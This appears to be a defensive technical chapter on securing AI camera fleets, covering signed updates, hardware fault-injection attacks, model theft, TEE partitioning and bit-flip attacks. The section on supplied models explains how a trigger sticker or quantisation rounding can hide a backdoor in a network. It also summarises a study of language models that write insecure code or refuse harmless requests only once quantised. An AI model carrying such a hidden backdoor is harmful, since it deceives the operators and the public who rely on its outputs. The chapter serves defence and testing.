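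When a device receives a manifest, it verifies the signature and then checks that the update is meant for that kind of device. It fetches the update only after both checks succeed, then installs it and verifies the result. The device verifies the installed software again at every start, before loading and running it. Checking a signature takes a lot of energy for a battery-powered sensor, so Moran and colleagues allow the start-up program to add its own message authentication code after the first check and verify that code instead from then on, provided the program can protect the secret key.

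The software's author signs the manifest, so the servers that distribute it need no special trust. An attacker who breaks into one can withhold updates but can't create one that the cameras will accept. The design also suits AI devices. A manifest can require the device to update several parts together, such as the crossing network and its thresholds, and *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (2025), a companion IETF draft, explicitly covers machine learning models.

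SUIT is not yet a finished standard. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved the manifest as a proposed standard, but more than a year later, in June 2026, IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* listed it as blocked in the publication queue. Draft 37 came out that month. Only two background documents, from 2021 and 2022, are final. A vendor who claims to support SUIT should therefore be able to name the draft it follows.

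### Old versions and spare copies

Signature checks alone don't stop an attacker from installing an old release with a known flaw. If the maker signed a release in 2024 and somebody found a serious flaw in it in 2025, the signature will still pass when an attacker sends that release to a camera in 2026. To prevent this, the device keeps a version counter that only goes up. Each manifest has a sequence number, and the device rejects any manifest whose number is below the counter.

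A camera's version counter has to be stored where an attacker can't reset it. Researchers at TU Berlin attacked a similar counter that limits PIN guesses on PCs. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* reports that they reset it on two AMD desktops by using an ordinary programming tool to restore an old copy of the flash memory. Some newer PCs use flash chips with a protected counter, but briefly disturbing the voltage exposed the protection key in one manufacturer's chips in about a second. The camera's counter therefore belongs in one-time programmable memory inside the processor. If each increase uses up one bit, monthly updates for 15 years need 180 bits, or 23 bytes.

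Most devices with enough storage keep two copies of their software in separate slots. The crossing camera runs from slot A while it writes an update to slot B, then restarts from B. If the power fails during the update, or the new version doesn't start, slot A still works. Storing two copies of the camera's neural network takes 8 MB instead of 4.

The counter and the spare copy can conflict. If the camera raises its counter as soon as it installs version 8, it can no longer return to the spare copy of version 7. The camera should start version 8, run a self-test that includes a few stored street images with known answers, report to the cloud service, and only then raise the counter. If a fault appears after that, the maker has to sign the old software again as version 9.

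### A hundred cameras first

Self-tests miss faults that depend on the weather or the wiring, so a careful operator installs an update on a few devices before the rest. Suppose an update makes 2% of cameras crash, or 200 across the fleet. If the city tries it on 100 randomly chosen cameras, the chance that none crashes is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 150 cameras, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 5%, and with 228 it falls to 1%.

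A sensible plan would be to update 100 cameras, then 1,000, then the rest. If the fault doesn't appear in the first batch, it will almost certainly appear in the second, where about 20 cameras would crash instead of 200.

This arithmetic assumes that the cameras are a random sample and that the fault is visible. If all 100 cameras come from one new housing estate, they may have the same hardware revision and equally clean lenses. A crash is easy to notice, but a camera that has stopped detecting wheelchairs appears to work normally, so the operator also needs to compare how often cameras running the new and old versions request extra time at similar crossings.

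Testing a security fix on 100 cameras for two weeks would leave the other 9,900 exposed to attacks like the Toronto researchers' worm, which used published security advisories. For an urgent fix, testing on 228 cameras for a few hours is probably a better compromise than testing on 100 for a few weeks.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

If one key signs everything, anyone who steals it can sign malicious firmware and models that devices will accept. The Update Framework, an open specification, reduces this risk by dividing signing among four roles. The root role specifies the keys for the other three and can replace them, and its own keys stay offline. The targets role signs the list of genuine files. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which record is newest. An organisation can also require several people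 to sign, such as three out of five for the root role.

The timestamp protects against an attack that a version counter can't detect. An attacker who controls a camera's network connection could keep sending it the same manifest forever, hiding any later fix. That manifest would still pass the camera's checks for forgeries and old versions. If the timestamp expires after a day, the camera can at least detect that there is a problem.

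Uptane adapts this design to cars and fits a camera fleet well. One repository holds the maker's list of genuine software, signed with keys that stay offline. A second, called the director, assigns versions to individual vehicles, and its keys must be online because it does this constantly. A device installs a version only if the first repository lists it and the director has assigned it to that device. The city could run its staged release from the director, and an attacker who broke into it could install only genuine releases. A version counter in each camera would also prevent the attacker from installing older releases.

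The Update Framework and Uptane are both more settled than SUIT. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software for running online services, gave The Update Framework its highest maturity level in 2019, and the first Uptane standard appeared the same year. A small company may find four roles and two repositories excessive, but it should still keep its release-signing key off the servers that deliver releases, and use different keys for test and production versions.

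### Backdoors in supplied models

A signature shows who released a model, but not whether the model is sound. If the maker signs a backdoored model, all 10,000 cameras will accept it, and secure boot will then prevent anyone without the key from replacing it.

The maker may not know about the backdoor. Few companies train a vision network from nothing, and many start from a free one that somebody else published. A dishonest publisher can add training images that contain a trigger, such as a particular yellow sticker, and label them "empty crossing". The finished network detects pedestrians normally unless one of them is wearing the sticker. A test on 50,000 ordinary street photographs finds nothing, because none of them contains the trigger. Huckelberry and colleagues report that backdoors work on the lightweight networks small devices use, and call for thorough screening before deployment.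 (A dishonest participant in joint training can plant one too.)

Quantisation gives the publisher another way to hide a backdoor. With a scale of 0.02, every original weight between 0.99 and 1.01 is stored as the number 50, which stands for 1.0. Rounding can therefore change a weight by up to 0.01 in either direction. Normally these errors mostly cancel out. If 1,000 weights feed one sum and every input is 1, the total error is typically about 0.2. A publisher who chooses the original weights so that all 1,000 errors have the same sign can change the sum by almost 10. The original network then passes every test, even with the trigger present, and the backdoor appears only after the maker quantises it.

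Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated a form of this in *Mind the Gap* (2025). They altered three language models so that the full-precision versions seemed harmless but the quantised versions misbehaved. They tested nine formats from GGUF, a family of compressed formats for running language models on one's own computer. The quantised models wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions. They also inserted content of the attackers' choice 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

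Language models are much larger than the crossing network, and these attacks needed no trigger beyond the quantisation itself. Earlier work by Hua Ma and colleagues is closer to the camera's case. They hid dormant backdoors in image classifiers and activated them with the standard eight-bit conversion in TensorFlow Lite, a common toolkit for small devices. They reported success rates close to 100% on images with the trigger. Huckelberry and colleagues list it as an open question how well such backdoors survive a change of compression method.

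The maker should test the exact quantised file that will ship. A certificate for the original 32-bit network is not enough, even if the supplier is honest, because ordinary quantisation can also reduce accuracy. The maker should run the 32-bit and eight-bit versions on the same images and investigate any disagreement that rounding is unlikely to explain. If a tool that searches for backdoors can't read eight-bit files, as some can't, the maker can convert the stored integers back with the formula s × (q − z) and scan the result, which keeps the rounding that activates the backdoor. The signing system should then accept only a file whose hash matches the one in the test report.

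These measures remove the extra hiding place, but ordinary backdoors are also hard to find, and the tests may still miss a trigger. Further training on the maker's own images before quantisation may also disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen weights. It is safest for the maker to use a network whose origin it knows.

### Records of what is in the model

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product, and a model bill of materials does the same for a model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends both, and says the model's record should show its origin and version. For the crossing network, a useful record would include the base network and its publisher, the training images, the quantisation tool and its version, and the hash of the finished file. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for models in 2023 and 2024 respectively.

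Such a record is most useful when somebody discovers a backdoor in a popular free network. The city can search for that network's hash and know within minutes whether its cameras are affected. This works only if the record matches what the cameras are actually running. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) proposes a way for the update system to send an updated device's bill of materials to whoever manages the fleet. But suppliers write their own bills of materials, and a dishonest supplier can leave things out.

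Signing tools protect the model on its way from the publisher to the device maker. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the full list of hashes, so nobody can replace a file unnoticed. Publishers can sign with a conventional key or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. The crossing camera doesn't need this software, because the maker checks the publisher's signature once, when the model arrives, and the camera checks only the maker's signature.

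### Breaking secure boot with the chip in hand

Everything so far assumes that the chip carries out its checks correctly. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the one-time memory of a locked RP2350. Nobody managed it within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four successful attacks, and the company paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found another. The table includes the fixes in A4, a later revision of the chip.

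| Found by | Method | Effect | Fixed in A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the power to the one-time memory | The chip misread its settings and turned debugging back on | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Disturbing the supply voltage | The chip skipped an instruction and ran unsigned code | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | The chip checked the signature of different data from the code it then ran | Yes |
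| IOActive | Imaging the memory with an ion beam | Researchers could partly read stored bits | No |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | The chip left part of the one-time memory unlocked | Yes |

All five attacks need physical access to the chip, but they succeeded even though its designers had expected fault injection and built in detectors for it. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated the detectors' effectiveness, the difficulty of causing several well-timed faults, and the cost of a laser attack. The chip can also insert random delays to make faults harder to time, but Raspberry Pi now advises against using them because in practice they can make timing easier.

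Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced the repaired revision about a year after the chip's launch. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock. The repairs are in the chip's wiring, so a software update cannot add them to existing chips. On old chips, changing permanent settings blocks two of the attacks but disables some features. When it published the results, Raspberry Pi had no such remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack. An owner who needs protection against either has to replace the hardware, so a buyer should check the revision printed on the chip.

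Ion-beam imaging still works on A4. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each secret bit alongside its opposite, because the images can't yet distinguish the pair 01 from 10. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* concerns a different weakness, the leakage of the firmware's decryption key through power use. After almost six months without a winner, the company switched off one of the protections to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of a winner in those six months is encouraging but weak evidence that the protections work, since people capable of such an attack may have better-paid work.

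Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (September 2026) reported that Ledger Donjon, a cryptocurrency wallet maker's security team, had used a laser to re-enable debugging on an RP2350 and read the secret from the first challenge. Hackaday does not mention the chip's revision, so it is unclear whether this is a new failure of revision A4.

Chips designed purely for security can fail in the same way. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an attack on one such chip. The team began on 23 December 2025 and made the chip accept a false signature on 26 January 2026. Loading and running altered firmware took about an hour on average. The manufacturer, Tropic Square, then proposed disabling the mode in which the chip accepts updates. The team used another fault to force the chip back into that mode, with a success rate near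 90%, and still completed the attack in under an hour. Tropic Square has confirmed that all production versions in the field are affected.

Fault injection equipment is getting cheaper. *Fraktal's Open Source Laser Fault Injection Rig Has a Surprise Second Use*, from 2024, describes a laser rig that costs under $550. Thomas Roth of Hextree claims, in Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack*, that essentially anyone with some basic skill can now do fault injection. That seems too strong for finding a new attack, since Muench spent several months on his, but more plausible for repeating a published one.

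This matters for the camera even though its main processor is larger than an RP2350. Muench, Cullen and colleagues point out in *Security through Transparency* (2025) that microcontrollers often serve as the root of trust for bigger systems. Defenders should assume that anyone who can take a camera off its pole can, with enough time and money, make it run unsigned software. A camera that disappears for a week and then turns up should be scrapped, or at least given a new processor, even if it starts normally.

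Secure boot is still worth having because it forces an attacker to work on one camera at a time. At an hour per chip, 10,000 cameras would take one team almost five years of 40-hour weeks, not counting the time needed to reach each camera. A hacked camera also doesn't contain the key that signs updates, so the attacker can't sign firmware for the others. The maker loses part of this advantage if every chip holds the same firmware decryption key, and Raspberry Pi advises giving each device its own.

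## Keeping the model secret and its computation isolated

Secure boot and signed updates keep foreign software off a device, but they don't hide the data stored on it. Anyone can read a signed model file, so a thief who copies the flash memory of one crossing camera gets the neural network that runs on all 10,000.

### What a copied model is worth

When someone copies the model, the maker loses an advantage it paid for with training time and street images. The city is also at risk, because an attacker can practise fooling the copy at home, where failed attempts don't appear in the city's logs. The phone-app experiment described earlier shows how much that practice can help.

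A copy may also reveal training data. Membership inference attacks work out whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by using the fact that models are more confident about examples they have already seen. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this attack on 12 combinations of network and image collection in *No Privacy Left Outside*. With full access to the model, they guessed correctly about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attack could suggest that the maker of the crossing network had kept a photograph it promised to delete, which would be awkward but less serious than the same leak from a network trained on medical records. Huckelberry and colleagues also list model inversion, which reconstructs training examples, and note that no theory yet predicts how well a given model resists it.

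The crossing's safety shouldn't depend on keeping the model secret, since an attacker may be able to buy the same camera. Secrecy is still worthwhile if it is cheap, because it makes an attack slower and more expensive to prepare.

### Three ways to copy a model

The simplest way to copy a model is to read its file from storage. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps, which extracted 16,500 models. Encryption and scrambled code don't necessarily help, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. The tool DeMistify finds the parts of an app that load and run the model, then generates scripts that call them. This made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps usable by someone else.

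An attacker who can't read the model file can watch the hardware while it runs. In another experiment that the review describes, researchers timed the operations on a phone's graphics processor and identified the network's architecture, its layers and how they connect. They were right every time under fixed compiler settings, and 97.2% of the time when the names of the operations were disguised. An attacker can use the architecture to work out which public network to start from. This side channel doesn't reveal the weights, although the radio-emission experiment on microcontrollers mentioned earlier did recover them. The Android analysis found that side-channel and memory-reading techniques often worked in the laboratory but failed on real apps, so storage is probably the first thing to protect.

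The third way requires only the model's outputs. The attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute that behaves similarly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a test on ten real apps in which adversarial inputs developed using such substitutes fooled the original models 66.60% of the time.

### Ten queries a second

Limiting the number of queries would do little to protect the crossing camera against substitutes. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of theft usually takes tens of thousands of queries, and any limit has to allow the 864,000 inferences the camera runs on an ordinary day. At that rate, a thief who points a stolen camera at a screen can get 30,000 outputs in 50 minutes.

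*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter limit. The model's owner authorises a fixed number of inferences, and the device refuses to run more until the owner renews the permission. To hold a thief below 30,000 queries, the crossing camera would need a renewal every 50 minutes, and a longer network outage would switch it off. The method suits devices used a few times a day much better than ones that run continuously.

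Restricting what each answer contains helps more. A yes or no reveals at most one bit. Four million weights of eight bits each hold 32 million bits, so if the weights were random numbers, an exact copy would take at least 37 days at full speed. Real weights are far from random, and a rough copy is often good enough, so the actual time is much shorter. A confidence score reveals more per query than a yes or no, so the maker should remove it from anything that leaves the camera. This is already common on phones, where Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular apps and found that all of them returned only the label.

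A fixed camera could also return no result when the background no longer looks like the crossing it monitors. An attacker can get around this by pasting pedestrians into a picture of that crossing, but that takes extra work.

### Why a whole network rarely fits in a TEE

Running the entire neural network in a trusted execution environment would hide the weights from malicious software. On a phone-class chip, TrustZone switches the processor between a full operating system and a small separate one with its own reserved memory. On a microcontroller, the hardware marks each range of memory as secure or non-secure, and ordinary code can enter the secure part only at fixed points.

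Microcontrollers are the first devices to run out of secure memory. The board that Kiri and colleagues used has 64 KB of secure working memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. Their test network is tiny, but at 76 KB it still didn't fit in the secure memory. The crossing camera needs 4 MB, which is more than 60 times the board's secure memory.

Phone-class chips have more memory, but the accelerator is usually outside the TEE, so inference inside the TEE has to run without it and is slow. Zhang and colleagues measured this on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's TEE. Three image networks processed between 1.55 and 7.67 images a second inside the TEE, and between 103 and 495 on an unprotected graphics processor. At the TEE speeds, none of them would keep up with the camera's ten frames a second. The camera may run a lighter network, but its processor is also slower than a desktop's. Newer TEEs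 have much more protected memory, but most of them are for cloud servers, as Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet*.

### Splitting the network

Partitioning puts only the sensitive part of a network in the TEE and runs the rest on the ordinary processor or accelerator. Deciding which part is sensitive is difficult. A network is made of layers, each processing the output of earlier ones. Linear layers multiply and add, and they hold most of the weights. Non-linear layers apply a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

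Zhang and colleagues attacked five published schemes, each of which protects a different part of the model. Their attacker downloads a public network with the same architecture, copies in the weights the scheme leaves exposed, and trains the result on the victim model's outputs, using fewer than 1% as many outputs as there were training images. The table compares each result with that for a model that runs entirely inside the TEE, and also includes their own scheme, TEESlice.

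| Scheme | Inside the TEE | Accuracy of the stolen copy (whole model in TEE = 1) | Correct guesses about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 70% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 4.28 | 70% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 67% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 64% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights and the non-linear layers | 3.91 | 62% |
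| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 58% |
| TEESlice | Small private additions and the non-linear layers | 1.23 | 50% |
| Whole model in TEE | Everything | 1.00 | 50% |

For example, an unprotected ResNet18, a common image network, was 95.9% accurate on one set of small photographs. A copy stolen from a model protected by DarkneTZ was 87.6% accurate, while a copy of a fully shielded model was only 19.9% accurate. On average, ShadowNet was no better than no protection, because the attacker used the public network to undo the disguise and recovered 95% of the hidden weights.

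These schemes fail because of the order in which makers work. A maker typically starts with a public network and continues training it on private images, which changes the weights in every layer. Whatever the maker then leaves outside the TEE contains some of what the network learned. Protecting more of the network helps only when nearly everything is inside. To match full shielding against theft, four of the schemes needed between 82% and 95% of the computation in the TEE on average, and the share varied too much between networks to predict. (ShadowNet has no such setting.)

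TEESlice reverses the order. The maker leaves the public network's weights unchanged, attaches small extra pieces called slices, and trains only those on private images. The slices run in the TEE and account for most of the roughly 5% of computation done there. The public part's linear layers run outside, where a thief can copy only weights that are already public. Accuracy was on average 0.34% lower, in relative terms, than that of ordinary networks, excluding one older network that TEESlice improved. On the desktop, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second. With ResNet18, it was six to eight times faster than running everything in the TEE, but four to six times slower than running without protection.

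The numbers passing between the two parts could reveal what the slices do, so the TEE masks them. Suppose a layer on the accelerator multiplies its input by 3, and the TEE needs the result for 5. The TEE adds a random mask of 7 and sends out 12. The accelerator returns 36, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 7 = 21 to get 15. The accelerator never handles the 5 or the 15. Each mask is safe to use only once, because subtracting two inputs with the same mask reveals the difference between the original inputs.

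The TEE must have the 21 in advance, and the speed figures don't include the work of calculating it. A phone can do this work overnight, but a crossing camera has no idle time and would need 864,000 fresh sets of masks a day. Masks prepared in advance may also be a weak point. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) is about attacks on language models protected in a similar way.

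A public starting network may contain a backdoor, and an attacker can study it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite researchers who identified the public networks behind ten apps and used them to prepare adversarial inputs. These inputs worked over three times as often as blind attempts.

For quantised networks like the camera's, Yu Sun and colleagues proposed TSQP in 2025. As Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe it, the TEE holds the scales and ordinary memory holds the stored integers. A thief who finds q = 50 can't tell whether s × (q − z) is 1.0 or 0.1. Hiding the scales would give little protection by itself, because one scale covers a whole group of weights and a thief could estimate it by comparing the model with a public network. TSQP therefore also changes the parameters to make them look less like public ones.

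Mao and colleagues compared TSQP with their own scheme, Amulet, which disguises all the weights so that data passes through the TEE only at the start and end of each inference. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long with Amulet as with no protection, and TSQP took about two to three times as long as Amulet. The comparison is unfair to TSQP as it would run on a camera, because they replaced its integer arithmetic with slower floating-point arithmetic to match the other schemes. They also offer a proof that Amulet's disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, though the proof doesn't cover side channels. After what happened to ShadowNet, a maker should wait for outsiders to attack Amulet before relying on it.

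The speeds of TEESlice and Amulet were measured on a desktop and a laptop with powerful graphics processors, so a vendor who offers partitioning should provide measurements from the camera's chip.

### How much code belongs inside

Designers generally agree that keys belong in the trusted execution environment (TEE), but they disagree about whether the program that runs the neural network does too. Putting the program there protects it from a hacked operating system, but also makes it part of the trusted computing base, which is all the code and hardware that must be correct for a security claim to hold. On a microcontroller, the same secure memory usually holds the device's keys and may hold its update software, so one bug in the program could expose both.

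Kiri and colleagues argue for running the inference program outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), in ordinary memory that a small piece of secure code blocks all other software from accessing. Their design needs 1,523 lines of trusted code, compared with 34,865 if inference runs in the TEE, and the number stays the same when the maker changes the neural network. If one line in 1,000 had a flaw, the trusted code would contain about two flaws instead of 35. Line counts are a crude measure, since a widely used library may have fewer bugs per line than new security code.

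A maker who moves the program out still has to choose which weights to hide. In their tests, Kiri and colleagues encrypted only the last three layers, which is similar to the choice that leaked badly in DarkneTZ. Their design can instead encrypt the whole model if given more memory, and a maker who adopts it should probably use that option.

Keeping the inference program out of the TEE seems right for the crossing camera. An attacker who steals the neural network can prepare better attacks, but one who takes over the secure memory can impersonate the camera and may be able to install altered software.

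### What each protection stops

| Protection | Main cost | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored model | A short delay at start-up and a safe place for the key | Someone who copies the flash chip | Someone who reads working memory or finds the key |
| A different key in each device | An extra production step and a register of keys | Someone who moves the encrypted file to another device | Someone who extracts the decrypted model from one camera |
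| TEE | Slower inference or a more complicated design | Malicious software that controls the operating system | Many side channels, fault injection and queries |
| Cryptographic computation | Far too much processing for small devices | In principle, someone who can read all of the memory | Queries |

Encryption is fast enough to use on every camera. On the microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues used, checking and decrypting weights took roughly 1.7 milliseconds per additional kilobyte. At that rate, a 4 MB network would take about seven seconds at each start-up, and the camera's larger processor should be faster.

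With device-bound keys, the maker can encrypt the network once with a model key, then encrypt that key separately for each camera, so 10,000 cameras don't need 10,000 encrypted copies of the network. This stops somebody from copying the file into a counterfeit camera. However, every camera decrypts the same network, so a thief who extracts it from one camera has the network used in all of them, whereas a stolen identity key compromises only the camera it came from.

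Cryptographic computation includes homomorphic encryption, which does arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Zhang and colleagues rule it out for phones and small devices because it takes too much processing. Even with a much faster chip, it would suit the crossing camera badly. It protects a secret from the machine that does the arithmetic, so the key that decrypts the answer has to be kept on a different machine. If the key were on the camera, a thief could take it and decrypt the weights as well, but if it were on a server, the camera couldn't act during a network outage.

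The city should therefore ask for encrypted models, with a separate key for each device stored in its TEE. Partitioning is worth the added delay and complexity mainly for a maker whose model would be valuable to a competitor.

### Retired and stolen cameras

A camera taken out of service still holds the model, its keys and perhaps some footage. Deleting the files usually removes only the entries that point to the data. Overwriting them can also leave the old data behind, because many flash chips spread out wear by writing new data to a different place. The camera's spare software slot holds a second copy of the model.

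Encryption makes erasing the model much easier. If everything in flash is encrypted, erasing a 32-byte key makes all the copies there unreadable at once. If the key is in one-time programmable memory, the device can destroy it by setting every bit to 1, provided the chip still allows writing there. Working memory also needs clearing. Kiri and colleagues' microcontroller erased about 39 KB of decrypted weights in under 3 milliseconds.

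The city should cancel the camera's identity on the server first, so that a mistake in the later steps doesn't leave a working login. Staff can then erase the keys and check the result by trying to log in as that camera and to start it. If a camera is too damaged to switch on, it can't erase itself, so someone has to physically destroy its memory chips and processor.

Theft is harder to deal with because a remote erase command works only if the thief connects the camera to the network. The server can cancel the camera's identity within minutes, but it can't take back the model. As a precaution, the server can keep the model key and send it to the camera at each start-up, so that a camera unplugged from its pole contains only encrypted weights. But if the network is down when the camera restarts after a power cut, the camera can't run the model. That may be acceptable at a crossing where the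 signals can fall back to safe fixed timing. Without such a fallback, it would be better to store the key in the camera and accept that a determined thief may get the model.

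## Guarding stored weights against induced memory errors

The crossing camera checks its model file at start-up and then runs the copy in working memory, possibly for weeks. In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes a few bits of that copy. The firmware and inference runtime remain unmodified, and the file in flash still matches its signature. A damaged weight is still a valid number, so the camera keeps running but gives wrong answers.

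### What one flipped bit does

The earlier example of a weight that changed from 50 to −78 shows the largest change one bit flip can make to an eight-bit weight. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it always shifts the weight by 128 steps. A weight of 5 becomes −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping the bottom bit shifts the weight by only one step.

Quantised networks also contain wider numbers, called biases. An image network consists largely of channels, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the picture. A channel multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, and then adds a constant, the bias. The sum needs 32 bits to avoid overflowing, and common toolkits such as TensorFlow Lite also store the bias in 32 bits so that the processor can add it directly. Flipping bit 30 of a bias shifts it by 2^30, or about 1.07 billion steps.

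Those steps are the same size as the steps of the running sum. If a weight is wrong by 128 steps and its input has the value 127, the sum is wrong by 16,256. The bias flip makes the sum wrong by about 66,000 times as much, at every position in every image. The runtime then clips the result to the eight-bit range, so the whole channel sticks at its maximum or minimum. A channel that had learned to respond to wheels would then give the same output for wheels and for sky.

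### From Rowhammer to bit search

DRAM, the main working memory of computers and phones, holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks and needs regular refreshing. In 2014 Kim and others described how a program can access some rows of memory so often that neighbouring rows leak faster and some of their bits flip. The effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory it has no permission to write to.

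Hong and others applied the idea to neural networks in 2019. Their networks used 32-bit floating-point weights. Some of those bits hold an exponent, so a single flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. One well-chosen flip could make a network lose over 90% of its accuracy, according to the summary in *The Weight of a Bit*. Eight-bit weights have no exponent, so quantisation came to look like a defence.

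The same year, Rakin, He and Fan showed how to damage quantised networks by searching for the bits that do the most harm when flipped. The search estimates how much each flip would increase the network's errors on a batch of test data, tries the most promising flips, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. About 13 flips were enough to make a network nearly useless. In 2020 a team used Rowhammer to carry out such an attack, called DeepHammer, on a computer with an Intel processor. But the attacker needed the weights and some test data, and could use only bits that the memory chip would flip.

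### The fragile numbers in a quantised network

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack that works without knowing the weights or targeting exact bits. It targets the small tensors (arrays of numbers) that quantised networks keep at high precision, rather than the eight-bit weights. In image and audio networks these are the 32-bit biases. In language models they are mainly the normalisation weights, which rescale the data between layers.

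The researchers flipped one random bit at a time and measured how far the network's raw scores moved. Across six image and audio networks, a flip in a typical bias tensor moved the scores roughly 8 to 110 times as far as a flip in a typical eight-bit tensor (65 to 12,000 times when comparing squared changes). In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in a quantised tensor did not change it.

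They then attacked ten models and counted a run as successful if the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. With up to 32 flips, the attack succeeded in at least 89.8% of runs on each of the six smaller networks. With up to 64 flips, it succeeded in at least 81.5% of runs on each of four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Successful attacks on the hardest model took a median of 24 flips, while four of the smaller networks needed two to four.

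Using fewer bits for the weights didn't help, because the biases stayed at 32 bits. On two networks with four-bit and six-bit weights, between 94.6% and 98.7% of attack runs succeeded. Flipping 64 random bits across all the parameters barely changed the median accuracy of five of the six smaller networks. Quantisation therefore seems to protect well against accidental errors but poorly against an attacker who targets the biases.

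These success rates assume that every flip the attacker wants takes place. The team also ran the full attack on a desktop computer with ordinary protections against Rowhammer. The four language models fell to chance accuracy, and ResNet50, an image network, fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. Another network decides whether a photograph contains a person, which is nearly the same job as the crossing camera's. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 52.8%, and guessing would score 50%.

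### How much of this applies to a camera

CoarseHammer requires a malicious program on the same hardware as the model, knowledge of the network's architecture, and fragile tensors stored in DRAM that the program can disturb. Anyone who can buy the same camera can easily learn the architecture. Vulnerable memory is common too. Abumandour and colleagues cite a 2022 study, Blacksmith, that flipped bits in all 40 memory modules it tested.

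Getting a program onto the camera is harder. The crossing camera shouldn't run anybody else's software, so an attacker would first have to break into some minor service on it. An attacker who gains full control of the operating system can write new biases directly and doesn't need Rowhammer. The attack therefore matters most for robots, cameras and vehicles that run downloadable apps alongside their models. The paper also cites a 2020 technique for causing Rowhammer errors through network requests, which would remove the need to get a program onto the device, but CoarseHammer doesn't use it. The desktop test is weak evidence about any particular embedded board, which may have different memory and a different inference runtime.

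Makers can stop one program from using Rowhammer against another by physically separating the programs' memory. Citadel, which does this, uses 7.2% more memory on average. For a camera that runs only the maker's software, effort is probably better spent keeping outside programs off the device.

### Lasers, voltage and magnetic pulses

A microcontroller usually has no DRAM. It keeps its weights in flash and its working data in SRAM, which stores bits in small circuits rather than as charges that leak. Rowhammer therefore doesn't apply, and an attacker has to disturb the chip physically to cause memory errors.

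Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, induced errors in weights stored on a microcontroller with 128 kB of flash. Their network had 620 parameters and recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. They milled away the chip's packaging and fired a laser at the flash as the processor read the weights. The laser could force a bit to 1 but not to 0. For example, forcing the top bit to 1 turns a weight of 5 into −123 but leaves a weight of −5 unchanged. They used a simulation to choose the most harmful bits. Forcing five of them, 0.1% of the total, cut accuracy to 39%, and forcing ten cut it to 25%.

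The researchers evaluating the chip knew every weight and added a signal to the code to time the laser. A real attacker would have to work out the timing and the flash layout, which is slow but possible on a camera they own.

The fault changed only the value that reached the processor, while the stored weight stayed correct. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) also describes this effect in microcontroller flash. A program that later hashes the flash would therefore find nothing wrong, although neither study tested this.

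Voltage faults are cheaper to induce because the chip can stay in its package. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) tested them on a small, 340-weight network that learned to choose actions. Brief disturbances during inference changed the chosen action in a small fraction of trials but did not alter the stored weights. Disturbances during training could do permanent damage, in the worst cases turning all 340 weights into "not a number", a floating-point error value that spreads to every sum it enters. A device that only runs a finished model is not exposed to the training attack.

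Electromagnetic pulses can also corrupt memory through the chip's package. *The Weight of a Bit* reports an experiment that fired a single pulse at a 4 MB memory chip, the size of the crossing network, and then ran the damaged models on a separate graphics processor. The pulse corrupted between 6% and 8% of the bits on average, and accuracy collapsed in nearly all the floating-point models. The eight-bit version of VGG-11, a large image network, kept 68% accuracy when the pulse hit its middle layers but only 0.15% when it hit the first ones.

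That partial success probably wouldn't carry over to the crossing camera. VGG-11 has one layer of about 98 MB, and a pulse could reach only 4% of it, but the camera's entire network would fit in the damaged area. The eight-bit version of ResNet18, the smallest network in the experiment, scored 69% before a pulse and never above 7% after one.

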